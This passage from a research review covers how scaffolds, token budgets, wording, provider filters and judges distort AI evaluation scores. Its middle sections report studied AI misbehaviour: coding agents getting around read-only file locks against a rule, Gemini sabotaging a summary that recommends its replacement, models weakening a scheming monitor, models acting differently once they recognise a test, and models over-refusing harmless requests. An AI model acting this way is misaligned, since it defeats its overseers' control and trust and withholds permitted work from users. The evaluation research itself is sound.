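On the harder GAIA questions, GPT-5.5 came first with ReAct, Opus with the rater and Gemini with the executor. Sonnet was always fourth and Haiku always fifth. The rank correlation between any two of these rankings is 0.7. With ReAct, GPT-5.5 led Opus by about 20 points, more than chance can explain. With the other two scaffolds, the top three models were close enough for chance to reorder them. They are that close only if crashed runs are left out; if those runs count as wrong, Opus comes third with every scaffold. Changing the scaffold may therefore have removed GPT-5.5's lead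 over Opus, but there is no firm evidence that it reversed the order of any two models.

In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found more stable rankings across eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and over 70 model configurations. He tested whether evaluators could save money by running only part of a benchmark. In one test, he held out each scaffold in turn, chose tasks using results from the other scaffolds, and used scores on those tasks to predict the full scores of agents on the held-out scaffold.

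The best way of choosing tasks ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly, even on a scaffold that wasn't used to choose the tasks. Across all tests, the rank correlation was between 0.90 and 0.96. The predicted scores were less accurate than the rankings. They explained 90% of the variation in full scores when the other agents included some with the same scaffold, but 65% for a held-out scaffold.

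The high correlation between the short and full tests shows that some tasks can stand in for the whole benchmark. Each agent was one model in one scaffold, and its short test was part of its full test. Starace cites the correlation as evidence that rank order stays stable when scaffolds change, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would still beat Opus if both moved to a new scaffold. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds each.

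*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) ran the same models under the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 points and changed the ranking of the models. But the comparison used only 15 tasks, so 27 points is a difference of four tasks, and chance could account for much of it.

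A scaffold can also hide the differences between models. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results, which left the model almost nothing to decide. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script without a language model scored 96.8.

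A separate fault was that the scoring program checked the form of the submission but not the data, so a set of invented records scored as high as the correct one. When Zhang and colleagues left the decisions to the models and compared the records with the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.97 out of 1. Correcting the scoring alone left every model tied. A researcher looking for a link between capability and controllability would have found hardly any variation in the original capability scores.

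### Scaffolds and safety

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct calls with three scaffolds on four safety benchmarks. The preregistered study covered six models from different developers and 60,112 scored responses.

The BBQ benchmark has 800 multiple-choice questions about short passages and tests whether answers rely on social stereotypes. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. A third set of 500 requests tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that look dangerous. The last set tests sycophancy with 500 opinion questions from users who make their own views clear. These benchmarks measure related tendencies more than obedience to a rule, but they have the same measurement problems as a compliance test.

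Averaged over all four benchmarks, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct and 75.0% with a critic. Both differences from direct calls were within two points, which Gringras had decided in advance to treat as practically no effect. With map-reduce, 68.6% of responses were safe, 7.3 points fewer than with direct calls.

The ReAct result is weaker evidence than it looks. The scaffold tested had only a calculator, a notepad and a tool for searching the text of the question. The model used a tool in about a quarter of the runs. In the rest, the scaffold called the model only once, so most of the comparison was between single calls with slightly different prompts. Agents with web access and real tasks could behave quite differently.

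Map-reduce lowered scores most on TruthfulQA, where the share of correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras traced part of the loss to answer options missing from the worker prompts. In 150 recorded map-reduce runs, half of the original questions contained lettered options, but only 8 of the 423 worker prompts did.

On BBQ, the right answer is often that the passage doesn't give enough information. Suppose a passage mentions two people and the question is which of them was forgetful. A worker that never sees the option "not enough information" may be more likely to pick one of the two people. The last call sees the options, but it also sees the worker's answer.

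To test this explanation, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. The table gives the number of safe or correct answers.

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 |
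| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 |

Opus recovered nearly all of its loss, three models recovered between 40 and 66% of theirs, and Llama recovered none. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss for most of the models, but not all of it. The new prompts also included an instruction for the workers to take the options into account, which may have helped by itself.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to be why map-reduce lowers scores. When Gringras asked five models to reason step by step and left the question whole, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points. On the same questions, map-reduce lowered their scores by 5.5 to 30 points.

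The instructions inside a scaffold can matter more than the number of calls. In a follow-up with 300 questions from each of BBQ and TruthfulQA, Gringras kept a chain of four calls and changed only how insistent the instructions to check for bias or misconceptions were. The most insistent bias check lowered accuracy on BBQ for all six models, by 2 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. In most of the new errors, the model replied that it couldn't tell even though the passage gave the answer. The most insistent check for misconceptions raised every model's score on TruthfulQA, by up to 19 points.

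### Multiple choice or free text

If map-reduce turns a multiple-choice question into an open one, the format itself might change the score. Gringras tested this by giving five models 220 questions in both formats, and included two sets of knowledge questions for comparison.

| Test | Multiple choice | Free text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
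| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Format moved the scores by about 5 to 20 points, leaving aside the questions on facts about AI, of which there were only ten. Free text raised all three safety scores and lowered the score on MMLU, a capability test. Gringras suggests that it may be easier to recognise a correct fact in a list than to recall it, and easier to avoid flattering a user when no flattering option is listed, but didn't test either explanation.

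The scoring changed along with the format. A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, and a language model judged the free text. If the judge was more lenient than the program, part of the measured gain in safety comes from the change in scoring. A check of 30 free-text answers on BBQ found no lenient judgments, but the sample was small and the checker was also a language model.

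Changing the format also affected some models more than others. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's view in 57% of multiple-choice answers and 60% of free-text answers, while Opus resisted it in 42% and 75%. The least sycophantic of the five models was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice and Opus in free text.

### What a pooled average hides

Map-reduce raised the average score on the sycophancy benchmark by only 0.4 points, but individual models' shares of non-sycophantic answers changed much more.

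| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 points |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 points |

The gains and losses cancel almost exactly. But Llama's change differs from Opus's by 35.6 points on the same items, which shrinks Opus's lead over Llama from 38 points to about 2. So an average change near zero doesn't show that a scaffold has little effect on any particular model's score, or that a comparison between two models will hold when the scaffold is used.

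Gringras looked for a reason in the sub-questions that the models wrote for their workers. Opus mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions in half of its sets of sub-questions, and Llama did so in a quarter. Opus resisted the user's view in 19% of cases when it mentioned them, compared with 46% when it didn't. He did this analysis after seeing the results, and the user's view may have been harder to resist in the items where Opus mentioned it.

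Pooling also hides differences between kinds of question. On BBQ, the critic lowered accuracy from 85% to 68% where the passage contained the answer. Where it didn't, the critic raised accuracy from 97% to 99%. The overall result for the critic, less than one point below direct calls, combines that large loss with gains on other benchmarks such as TruthfulQA. (The benchmarks disagree enough that Gringras could not establish that one combined safety score ranks models reliably.)

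The mix of tests can distort comparisons between models in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest pooled safety score, 89.6%, but Gringras left the sycophancy benchmark out of its average because the provider had served those requests with an older Gemini model. The other five models' averages include sycophancy, on which none of them reached 50% with direct calls.

### How the scoring rule changed the findings

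An earlier version of the study used keywords to decide whether a model had refused a request. Keywords work badly with scaffolds, which tend to produce long responses that discuss the request before refusing or answering it. A keyword rule can misclassify that discussion as partial compliance.

Gringras later scored the 11,622 responses on the refusal benchmark with a language model, as he had originally planned. These scores agreed only weakly with those from the keyword rule, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. DeepSeek's refusals seemed to weaken by 14.2 points under the keyword rule, but strengthened by 3.6 points under the language model's scoring. The share of intermediate calls that seemed to leak information was 39.3% under the keyword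 rule and 4.4% under the language model's scoring.

The fifth finding barely changed. Map-reduce cut unnecessary refusals by 15.3 points when responses were scored by keywords and by 13.7 when they were scored by the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on about 95% of a sample of responses, which makes the new scores more credible, though both judges are language models and could share an error.

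### Compute limits

Evaluators usually limit compute by capping the tokens an agent can read and write on each task. If the agent reaches the cap without a correct answer, the run counts as a failure, even if the agent was making progress.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much the token cap affects scores. They ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks, using one ReAct scaffold and caps of 5 to 30 million tokens. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. Each model attempted each task ten times. It could keep submitting new answers in every run, and in half of the runs it learned whether each one was correct.

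| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
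| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Evaluators already use large budgets for the two programming benchmarks, so scores had less room to rise. HealthBench scores barely rose even though its budget was tiny, perhaps because the model can't test whether its medical advice is right. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

These are best-case scores, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points if the model was told whether it was right and 9 if it wasn't. A programmer can often provide such feedback by running tests, but someone asking an open research question usually can't.

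A fixed token budget understates the newest models' capabilities most, because harder tasks need more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared 289 software and cybersecurity tasks by how long each takes a skilled person. The smallest number of tokens used in a successful run of each task rose roughly in proportion to that time, so a cap cuts off the longest tasks first.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks that take a person 1, 4 and 16 hours, and an agent needs 1, 4 and 16 million tokens to solve them. An older model can solve only the first, however many tokens it has, while a newer model can solve all three. With a cap of 2 million tokens per task, both models score one out of three. With a cap of 20 million per task, the older model still scores one and the newer model scores three.

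AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task that models complete 80% of the time. For the most capable models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. On the benchmarks in the main study, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving more tasks, and more consistently. The newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only some of the benchmarks.

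McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. Using ten runs raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61% and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%, but newer models tended to gain less from the split on all five benchmarks. The pattern is rough because it comes from only six models, but it means that longer runs may widen the measured gap between old and new models, while repeated short runs may narrow it.

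None of these benchmarks measures compliance. A larger budget could lower a compliance score even if the model's tendencies stay the same, because more steps give an agent more chances to break a rule, just as more runs do. Scaffolds can also change the number of steps. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace's models averaged 22 tool calls per attempt with ReAct and about 6 with a planner and executor. An evaluator who counts the share of runs with a violation would therefore need to compare models over similar numbers of steps, or also report violations per step.

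## When an instruction changes behaviour, is that error or control?

If a capability score changes when an evaluator rewords the prompt, the change is measurement error, because the model's ability is presumably the same. A compliance score is harder to interpret. A controllable system changes its behaviour when the right people tell it to, so a compliance score that changes with the system prompt may reflect the controllability that the test should measure. An evaluator who counted all such changes as error would rate a model that ignored its system prompt highest.

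### Equivalent wording, new instructions and irrelevant context

When the company in the earlier example reworded its approval rule, its email assistant's compliance fell from 90% to 75%. The two wordings asked for the same thing, so the difference was error.

Suppose the company now adds a line to the system prompt that lets staff write to listed suppliers without approval. The share of outside messages that the assistant sends without approval rises from 10% to 40%. If the extra messages all go to listed suppliers, the assistant has obeyed people who were entitled to change the rule. The change in behaviour is then evidence of control, but a test that still applied the old rule would record it as a fall in compliance.

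Suppose instead that a salesperson mentions in passing that the company will replace the assistant next month, and the assistant starts skipping approval. The remark doesn't change the rule, and the salesperson has no authority to waive it. The assistant's reaction is a real weakness, because the company can't keep such remarks out of its staff's messages. It also causes measurement error, because the assistant's score will depend on whether the test includes the remark.

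Who wrote a sentence can matter as much as its content. An assistant that obeys "No approval needed today" is following an instruction if the company put it in the system prompt, but has shown a weakness if a stranger put it in an incoming email. Other cases are hard to classify, such as the hypothetical framing that made models more sycophantic in the reworded alignment tests.

### An explicit rule and a locked file

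In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested the effect of adding a rule. They took 100 recorded sessions between people and a coding agent, cut each one off partway through, and had a second model continue in the user's place. The agent then needed to edit a file that was read-only, so its attempt failed.

With no rule about read-only files, the three models got around the lock in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. This may not be poor control, because an agent could reasonably mistake the lock for a broken setting. Lim and Neo therefore reran the sessions with a project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer got around the lock in any session. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, still triggered the test's alarm in 13 sessions.

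Most of this change is a real response to the rule, not measurement error. Averaging the two versions would put all three models at roughly 45 to 55% and hide that two of them obeyed the rule every time. The ranking also changes, since Terra got around the lock most often without the rule and never with it. Only the version with the rule measures compliance, because the other version gave the models no explicit rule to follow.

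Kimi K3's failures also varied in kind, though each counts as one failure. In one session it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. In another it changed the file's permissions by reflex, then reread the rule, left the file alone and put the new code elsewhere.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a sentence or a tool

Irrelevant context is a bigger problem in tests for sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the people in charge would not approve of). *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) tested Google's Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments that gave an agent some reason to commit sabotage. Another model, the auditor, played the user and the surroundings. The Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3% of runs when the auditor only simulated the setting and watched, and in as much as 8% when it tried to provoke misbehaviour.

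The Google DeepMind team also built an agent to find the causes of misbehaviour. It recreates a scenario in a fixed form, checks that the misbehaviour recurs, and changes one thing at a time. In one scenario, a Gemini model had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing the model, and it sabotaged the task in 6.2% of runs. The rate fell to 0.2% when the investigating agent removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, and fell further when it removed phrases that described the model as a powerful agent in a sandbox.

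Under the earlier distinction, the sentence about wiping weights is irrelevant context. It doesn't authorise anyone to tamper with the spreadsheet, and a controllable model would write the same honest summary with or without it. But an evaluator who left that sentence out of the scenario would have found almost no sabotage.

The companion study *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) used less artificial tasks, giving Gemini models coding work in Google's alignment research code. In one task, the model reviewed changes that included an upgrade to a system for detecting scheming, so it had a chance to weaken a monitor of models like itself. None of the three models schemed without special prompting. Of ten prompts that encouraged the model to act as an independent agent, two led to scheming, and only in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

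The team also gave models hidden goals, such as securing legal personhood for language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview needed less nudging than Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which often ignored the added goals and agency prompts. A model that disregards part of its system prompt does better on the scheming test but would do worse on a test of instruction following, so the result is hard to read as a controllability score. Sabotaging a safeguard is still a failure if the prompt's author had no right to permit it, but the difference between the two models may partly reflect how closely they follow prompts.

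The tools an agent is given can affect its behaviour as much as the wording of its prompt. *Evaluating and Understanding Scheming Propensity in LLM Agents* (Elstner et al., 2026) varied the model, system prompt, tools, stakes and level of oversight in four realistic settings. Without added encouragement, scheming was close to zero except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 3% in one setting. Prompt passages designed to provoke scheming could produce high rates, but passages from the scaffolds of real products rarely did.

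In one case, according to the team's own summary, removing a single tool lowered the scheming rate from 59% to 7%. If the agent needed the tool to carry out its plan, removing it took away the opportunity without necessarily making the agent less inclined to scheme. If the tool only made the scheme seem more attractive, the drop is better evidence of the agent's tendencies. More oversight also sometimes increased scheming, by up to 25%, so an evaluator can't assume that a stricter setting gives a lower rate.

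### Product of the prompt, or a weakness in the model?

One reading of these results is that the prompts produced the rates. Lindner and colleagues found that making the simulations more realistic and removing nudges tended to bring sabotage close to zero. They also attribute many of the cases in the original 2 to 3% of runs to overeagerness, which includes pursuing a goal too hard and playing a role too readily. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may act out the part of a rogue AI. On this reading, the 6.2% reflects how the scenario was written more than how the model would treat a real spreadsheet.

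The opposing argument is that if one sentence can turn an honest summariser into a saboteur, that sensitivity is itself a form of misalignment, whatever causes it. People will write such sentences in ordinary documents, by accident or on purpose, and nobody can find and remove them all. Role-play is also a limited excuse, because a coding agent with access to real systems can still do damage while playing a part.

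The disagreement is partly about whether to measure typical or worst-case behaviour. For typical behaviour, the first reading is better supported. Unprompted scheming was rare or absent in both the honeypot tests and the study by Elstner and co-authors, and passages from real products seldom produced it. An evaluator who reported 59% as a model's normal scheming rate would be badly wrong. But when measuring worst-case behaviour, the evaluator is looking for rare triggers, so removing one to make the test fairer would defeat the test's purpose.

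Whether the changed behaviour counts as error or control, it isn't valid to compare a model that faced the trigger with one that didn't. Even giving every model the same trigger may not be enough, because different phrases may cause failures in different models. A sentence that investigators found by studying Gemini's failures is likely to cause more failures in Gemini than in a model whose triggers nobody has looked for.

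### When the model recognises a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Being tested should not affect whether a model follows a rule. If it does, the model has a weakness, and its score is a poor guide to its behaviour in real use. The error is systematic, because a model that recognises a scenario once will probably recognise it in later runs.

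The error doesn't always make models look safer. In the *Gram* simulations, Gemini usually behaved more safely when it recognised a test, but sometimes it concluded that the test was about its ability to deceive, and misbehaved in order to pass. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that pointed to the more familiar error, where a model looks safer because it recognises the test. Researchers used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, to make the model less likely to mention being tested. In some cases, it then became more likely to take misaligned actions.

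The model's belief about the test's purpose may explain part of this. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on the safety dataset FORTRESS. The model went along with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. To check whether the reasoning affected the behaviour, the experimenters inserted prepared openings into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 openings shifted the model's behaviour in the expected direction.

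Other experiments found much smaller effects. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the conflicting results. Schoen and colleagues (2025) changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar changes in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on the models' answers. The two opposite effects in Qwen3-32B might explain the small effects, because an average over both kinds of awareness could be near zero even if each kind mattered.

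Models may also differ in how awareness of a test affects them. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* steered several open reasoning models towards and away from this awareness, and found that the effect on their safety behaviour varied by model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's skill at spotting tests doesn't predict whether it will act on what it spots, or how well it can control whether it does. So subtracting the same number of points from every model's score can't correct a comparison for evaluation awareness.

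Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test can miss runs in which it recognises one, because models can distinguish tests from ordinary use without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on six open models and tested whether it could separate benchmark prompts from real users' messages. At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 for every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to benchmark prompts showed no stated awareness of a test. The probe's score for a prompt was also only weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned a test, with correlations below 0.19.

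The probe may have picked up something simpler than awareness. Benchmark questions differ from users' messages in topic and style, and a model could represent that difference without representing that someone is testing it. But steering the models along the probe's direction made them mention tests more often, which suggests that the direction is related to awareness. Either way, a low rate of stated awareness doesn't establish that a test seemed real to the model.

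Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model frequently stated that it was being tested, which the evaluator thought made the results unreliable.

Making the test more realistic at least removes some of the cues. Lim and Neo asked a judge to compare their continued sessions with other real sessions and pick the more realistic one. The judge chose the continued session 42% of the time and the untouched original 43% of the time. Scenarios that the auditor invented from scratch won only 29% of comparisons. In 900 continued sessions, the models voiced a suspicion of being tested only five times and never stated it as fact.

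### When the score describes the service

In the cases so far, the model itself produced the behaviour. But evaluators usually reach a commercial model through its provider's service, which may block a request before the model answers or replace the answer afterwards.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design, running each prompt five times per model. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from an even more tightly controlled organism. Every model received the same system prompt, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

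The four Claude models refused between 75% and 91% of the time. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to Anthropic's whole service, which may include filters outside the model. In a separate set of 15 prompts that any model should refuse, all of the Claude models' refusals were content filter notices. In the main test, 99.8% of their refusals had the reason code for safety policy. This is consistent with a filter but isn't independent evidence of one, because the scoring procedure automatically gives that code to filter notices.

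Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on whether to refuse in 697 of 703 matched runs. Similar training could explain this, but a filter in front of both models would explain it more easily. Their successor, Opus 4.7, refused 77% of the harmless requests, up from 33%. A researcher plotting refusals against capability might take this increase as a trend in the models, when Anthropic may only have changed a filter.

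To separate the two, an evaluator would have to run the same model with and without the filter. Agarwal (2026) did something close to this in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, testing Kimi K3 through a service with Moonshot's filter switched on and through another host without it. But the model reasoned before answering only in the filtered version, so any difference in results could come from the filter or the reasoning.

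The right score depends on its use. A laboratory choosing a research assistant should test the service with its filter, since that is what it will use. Someone asking whether more general models are harder to control needs to know what the model does without the filter, because a company can put the same filter in front of a weak model and a strong one.

A high refusal rate also isn't necessarily a sign of control. The system prompt in *RefusalBench* told the models to answer as completely as possible, so a model that refused a harmless request disobeyed the operator, even if it was obeying a developer policy that required the refusal. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless requests and 95.3% of the riskiest. Such similar rates don't look like careful obedience to either the operator or the developer.

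### What to average and what to report separately

An evaluator can sort most prompt variations in advance by asking what a fully compliant system would do under each one. If it would behave the same way, and the prompts differ only in wording or layout, the evaluator should average the results and report the spread. If the correct behaviour changes because someone with authority changed the instruction, the evaluator should score each condition against its own instruction and report the results separately.

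In the remaining case, a condition adds a fact, a pressure or a sign of a test without changing what the correct behaviour is. The evaluator should report results with and without the addition. An average of the two is useful only if its weights match how often the condition occurs in real use, and it can't replace the worst-case result. A service with a filter and the same model without one should count as two systems. If the evaluator can't decide whether two prompts are equivalent, it is safer to report their results separately, because readers can't recover separate results from an average.

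For example, Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of their prompts on five models with four different system prompts. The table gives the share of requests refused.

| Model | No system prompt | Researcher who weighs risks | User has credentials | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
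| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

These four conditions give different instructions, so averaging their results isn't meaningful. Amazon Nova Pro's mean would be about 22%, which isn't close to its rate under any of the four. Its jump to 86.7% mostly reflects control rather than measurement error, because the last system prompt instructed it to decline requests that could help someone make harmful biological agents. The Claude models were already refusing most requests, so their small changes don't show that they are more controllable. Most of those refusals were also filter notices, so the scores provide little evidence of how the models themselves respond to a system prompt.

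A large change in behaviour isn't necessarily correct either. A third of the 36 prompts concerned harmless human proteins. Even if Nova Pro refused every riskier request, it must also have refused at least 60% of the harmless ones to reach its 86.7% refusal rate. Mistral Large 3 erred the other way, refusing at most 53% of the riskier requests. To score how well the models obeyed the instruction, an evaluator would need to count both kinds of mistake.

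The scoring rule can reverse the apparent effect of an instruction. When Weidener and colleagues also counted replies labelled "non-responsive" as refusals, DeepSeek R1's refusal rate appeared to fall from 93.3% without a system prompt to 77.2% with the instruction to refuse when in doubt. But one of the three judges had given that label to 58% of the replies it scored, including long technical answers. Without the faulty label, the instruction raised R1's refusal rate from 15.0% to 31.1%.

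## How is the error divided among its sources, and how reliably do scores rank models?

The experiments described so far mostly changed one condition at a time, such as the wording, the scaffold or the token cap. A score depends on all of these at once, and an evaluator with a limited budget needs to know which ones cause most of the error. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, is a standard way to find out.

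### From a pilot study to a standard error

Suppose the company in the earlier examples is choosing between several models for its email assistant. It first decides to measure each model's compliance rate. It then lists the conditions that could have been different without changing the question: the test cases, the wording of the rule, the judge and the run. Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial on the method, that choosing the acceptable wordings takes judgement. A paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different test, so its effect shouldn't count as measurement error.

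The company next runs a pilot in which it tests every model on every case with every wording, has every judge score every response, and repeats each combination a few times. This lets it separate the effects of models, cases, wordings and judges. For example, it can average the scores for each wording over all the models, cases and judges. If those averages differ by more than chance would produce, wording has an effect of its own, and the variance of that effect is the *variance component* for wording. In practice, software estimates all the components together.

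The company can then use the components to predict the error of a test it hasn't run yet. For one model's average score x̄, the variance is roughly

Var(x̄) = σ²(i)/N + σ²(v)/V + σ²(j)/J + σ²(iv)/(NV) + σ²(ij)/(NJ) + σ²(vj)/(VJ) + σ²(e)/(NVJR)

where N is the number of test cases (items), V the number of wordings, J the number of judges and R the number of runs of each combination. The terms σ²(i), σ²(v) and σ²(j) are the variance components for items, wordings and judges. Two letters in brackets mean an interaction, so σ²(ij) is large if the judges disagree about particular items. The last term, σ²(e), is the remaining variance, including the differences between runs. The standard error is the square root of the total. This is a simplified version of a formula from Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, which also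 has terms for temperature.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the item variance is 0.04, the wording variance is 0.0009, and the other terms are negligible. The table shows the error of three designs.

| Items | Wordings | Variance from items | Variance from wording | Standard error | Wording's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.032 | 90% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.030 | 99% |
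| 400 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.014 | 47% |

Evaluators usually calculate the standard error from the items alone. With 400 items that gives 0.010, less than a third of the real figure of 0.032. Using ten times as many items barely helps, because the company still has only one wording and can't tell whether it happens to raise the score. Using ten wordings cuts the error by more than half, and the company can do this without any extra model runs by giving each wording to a different 40 of the 400 items. The standard error is then still 0.014, as long as the interactions really are negligible.

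The choice of items doesn't always count as a source of error. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for the US standards agency NIST, distinguish a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on all the questions the benchmark could have contained. An evaluator who only cares about the first can drop the item term, σ²(i)/N, from the formula. But most people who cite a benchmark want to draw a wider conclusion. Messing notes that several agent benchmarks report intervals based only on rerunning the same tasks, and for that wider conclusion these intervals are a lower bound on the uncertainty.

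### Errors that change the ranking

A shift that affects every model's score equally causes error in each score but not in the differences between models. The ranking can change only when a condition affects some models differently from others, which is called a model-by-condition interaction. For example, if a new wording raises model A from 80% to 90% and model B from 70% to 95%, B overtakes A.

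The reliability coefficient for ranking models therefore leaves out the shared effects:

Eρ² = σ²(m) / (σ²(m) + σ²(δ))

σ²(δ) = σ²(mi)/N + σ²(mv)/V + σ²(mj)/J + σ²(e)/(NVJR)

Here σ²(m) is the variance of the models' true scores, and σ²(δ) is the error variance that affects comparisons between models. The terms σ²(mi), σ²(mv) and σ²(mj) are the variances due to interactions of the model with items, wordings and judges, and σ²(e) again includes the higher-order interactions. Eρ² is the conventional symbol for the coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1.

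Kishore recommends a second coefficient, called dependability, when the models' scores matter as well as their ranking. This coefficient also counts effects shared by all the models as error. For example, if a company requires a compliance rate of at least 95%, a lenient judge could lift every model over that threshold without changing their ranking.

Suppose the models' true compliance rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, so σ²(m) is 0.0025, and all the item variance in the earlier example is interaction with the model. With 400 items and one wording, the reliability is 0.96 if the wording affects every model equally, but 0.71 if the wording variance is also all interaction. Using 4,000 items would raise the lower figure only to 0.73, while using ten wordings would raise it to 0.93.

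If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, the coefficient also determines the chance that scores rank two randomly chosen models in the right order, as follows.

| Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 85% |
| 0.9 | 90% |

Even at a reliability of 0.8, a conventional threshold for "good", scores put about one in seven pairs of models in the wrong order. Most of those pairs will have similar true scores.

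All this requires treating the model as the thing measured. The same data can produce a coefficient for the test items, which shows how consistently the judges pick out the worst responses. That coefficient could be high even if every model had the same compliance rate, in which case the test couldn't rank models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) makes this objection to earlier work, including Messing's, and argues that a coefficient for items measures the quality of the annotation. In Anand's data, differences between systems made up only about 4% of the variance in judges' scores on the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

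Reliability also depends on how hard the items are for the models being compared. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, measures the information in an item by P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. An item that a model passes half the time contributes 0.25, while one it passes 99% of the time contributes about 0.01. A test can therefore be reliable overall but nearly useless for separating the best models. A compliance test can have this problem if most of the models almost always follow its rules.

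### Judges and wording in a safety test

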